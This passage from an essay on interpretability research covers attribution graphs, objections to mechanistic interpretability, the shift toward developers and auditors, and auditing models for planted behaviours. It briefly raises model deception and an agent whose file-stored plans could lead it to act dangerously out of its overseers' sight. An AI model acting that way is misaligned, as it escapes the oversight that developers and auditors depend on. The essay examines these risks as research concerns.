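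The argument about size is strong against a complete description of a model but weaker against an explanation of one output. The account of 36+59 fits in a paragraph, and it predicted that the model could be made to answer 98. But it didn't predict the answer 91, which is the kind of detail that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short account to lose. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also looks more like their alternative than like tracing individual steps.

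*Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* raises a different objection, that future AI systems will do much of their thinking by interacting with the world outside the network. An agent that keeps its plans in files, for instance, could behave dangerously because of something in a file, which even a perfect account of its weights wouldn't include.

### From users to developers and auditors

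In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that LIME could faithfully explain any classifier's predictions. Researchers who trace computations have largely given up hope of a method that works for every model and prediction. They report how often the tracing fails and test each explanation separately. The DeepMind team has also given up hope of describing a whole network, a more ambitious goal that few people had in 2016.

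Researchers still hope to find out whether a model is right for the wrong reasons. Jaakkola wanted to verify that a model makes its prediction "in the right way", and the experiments on Dallas and on 36+59 are attempts to do that. Researchers also still look for hidden shortcuts, such as stray words like "Posting", but they now worry about deception as well.

The intended audience for explanations has changed the most. DARPA wanted analysts to know when to trust a system, and the MIT researchers wanted to give doctors evidence. An attribution graph would be of little use to either group, because it can contain hundreds of features even after simplification, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their software for exploring it takes time to learn. Judging when to trust a model is now mostly the job of developers before release, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or of auditors. Users benefit only if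 those people find problems and act on them.

Outside auditors also need access to the model's weights. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let anyone trace the computation inside models with public weights, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't use these tools on Claude, because its weights aren't public. Even access to the weights may not be enough, because in the 2026 AuditBench tests an AI agent was best at finding planted behaviours when it used tools that only query the model.

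Amodei notes that some lenders can't use AI models to assess mortgages because the law requires an explanation, and he thinks interpretability could remove this obstacle. But the Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation that the person affected by a decision can understand. A graph could help a bank check whether its explanation is true, but someone would still have to turn the graph into a reason that the applicant can understand and dispute.
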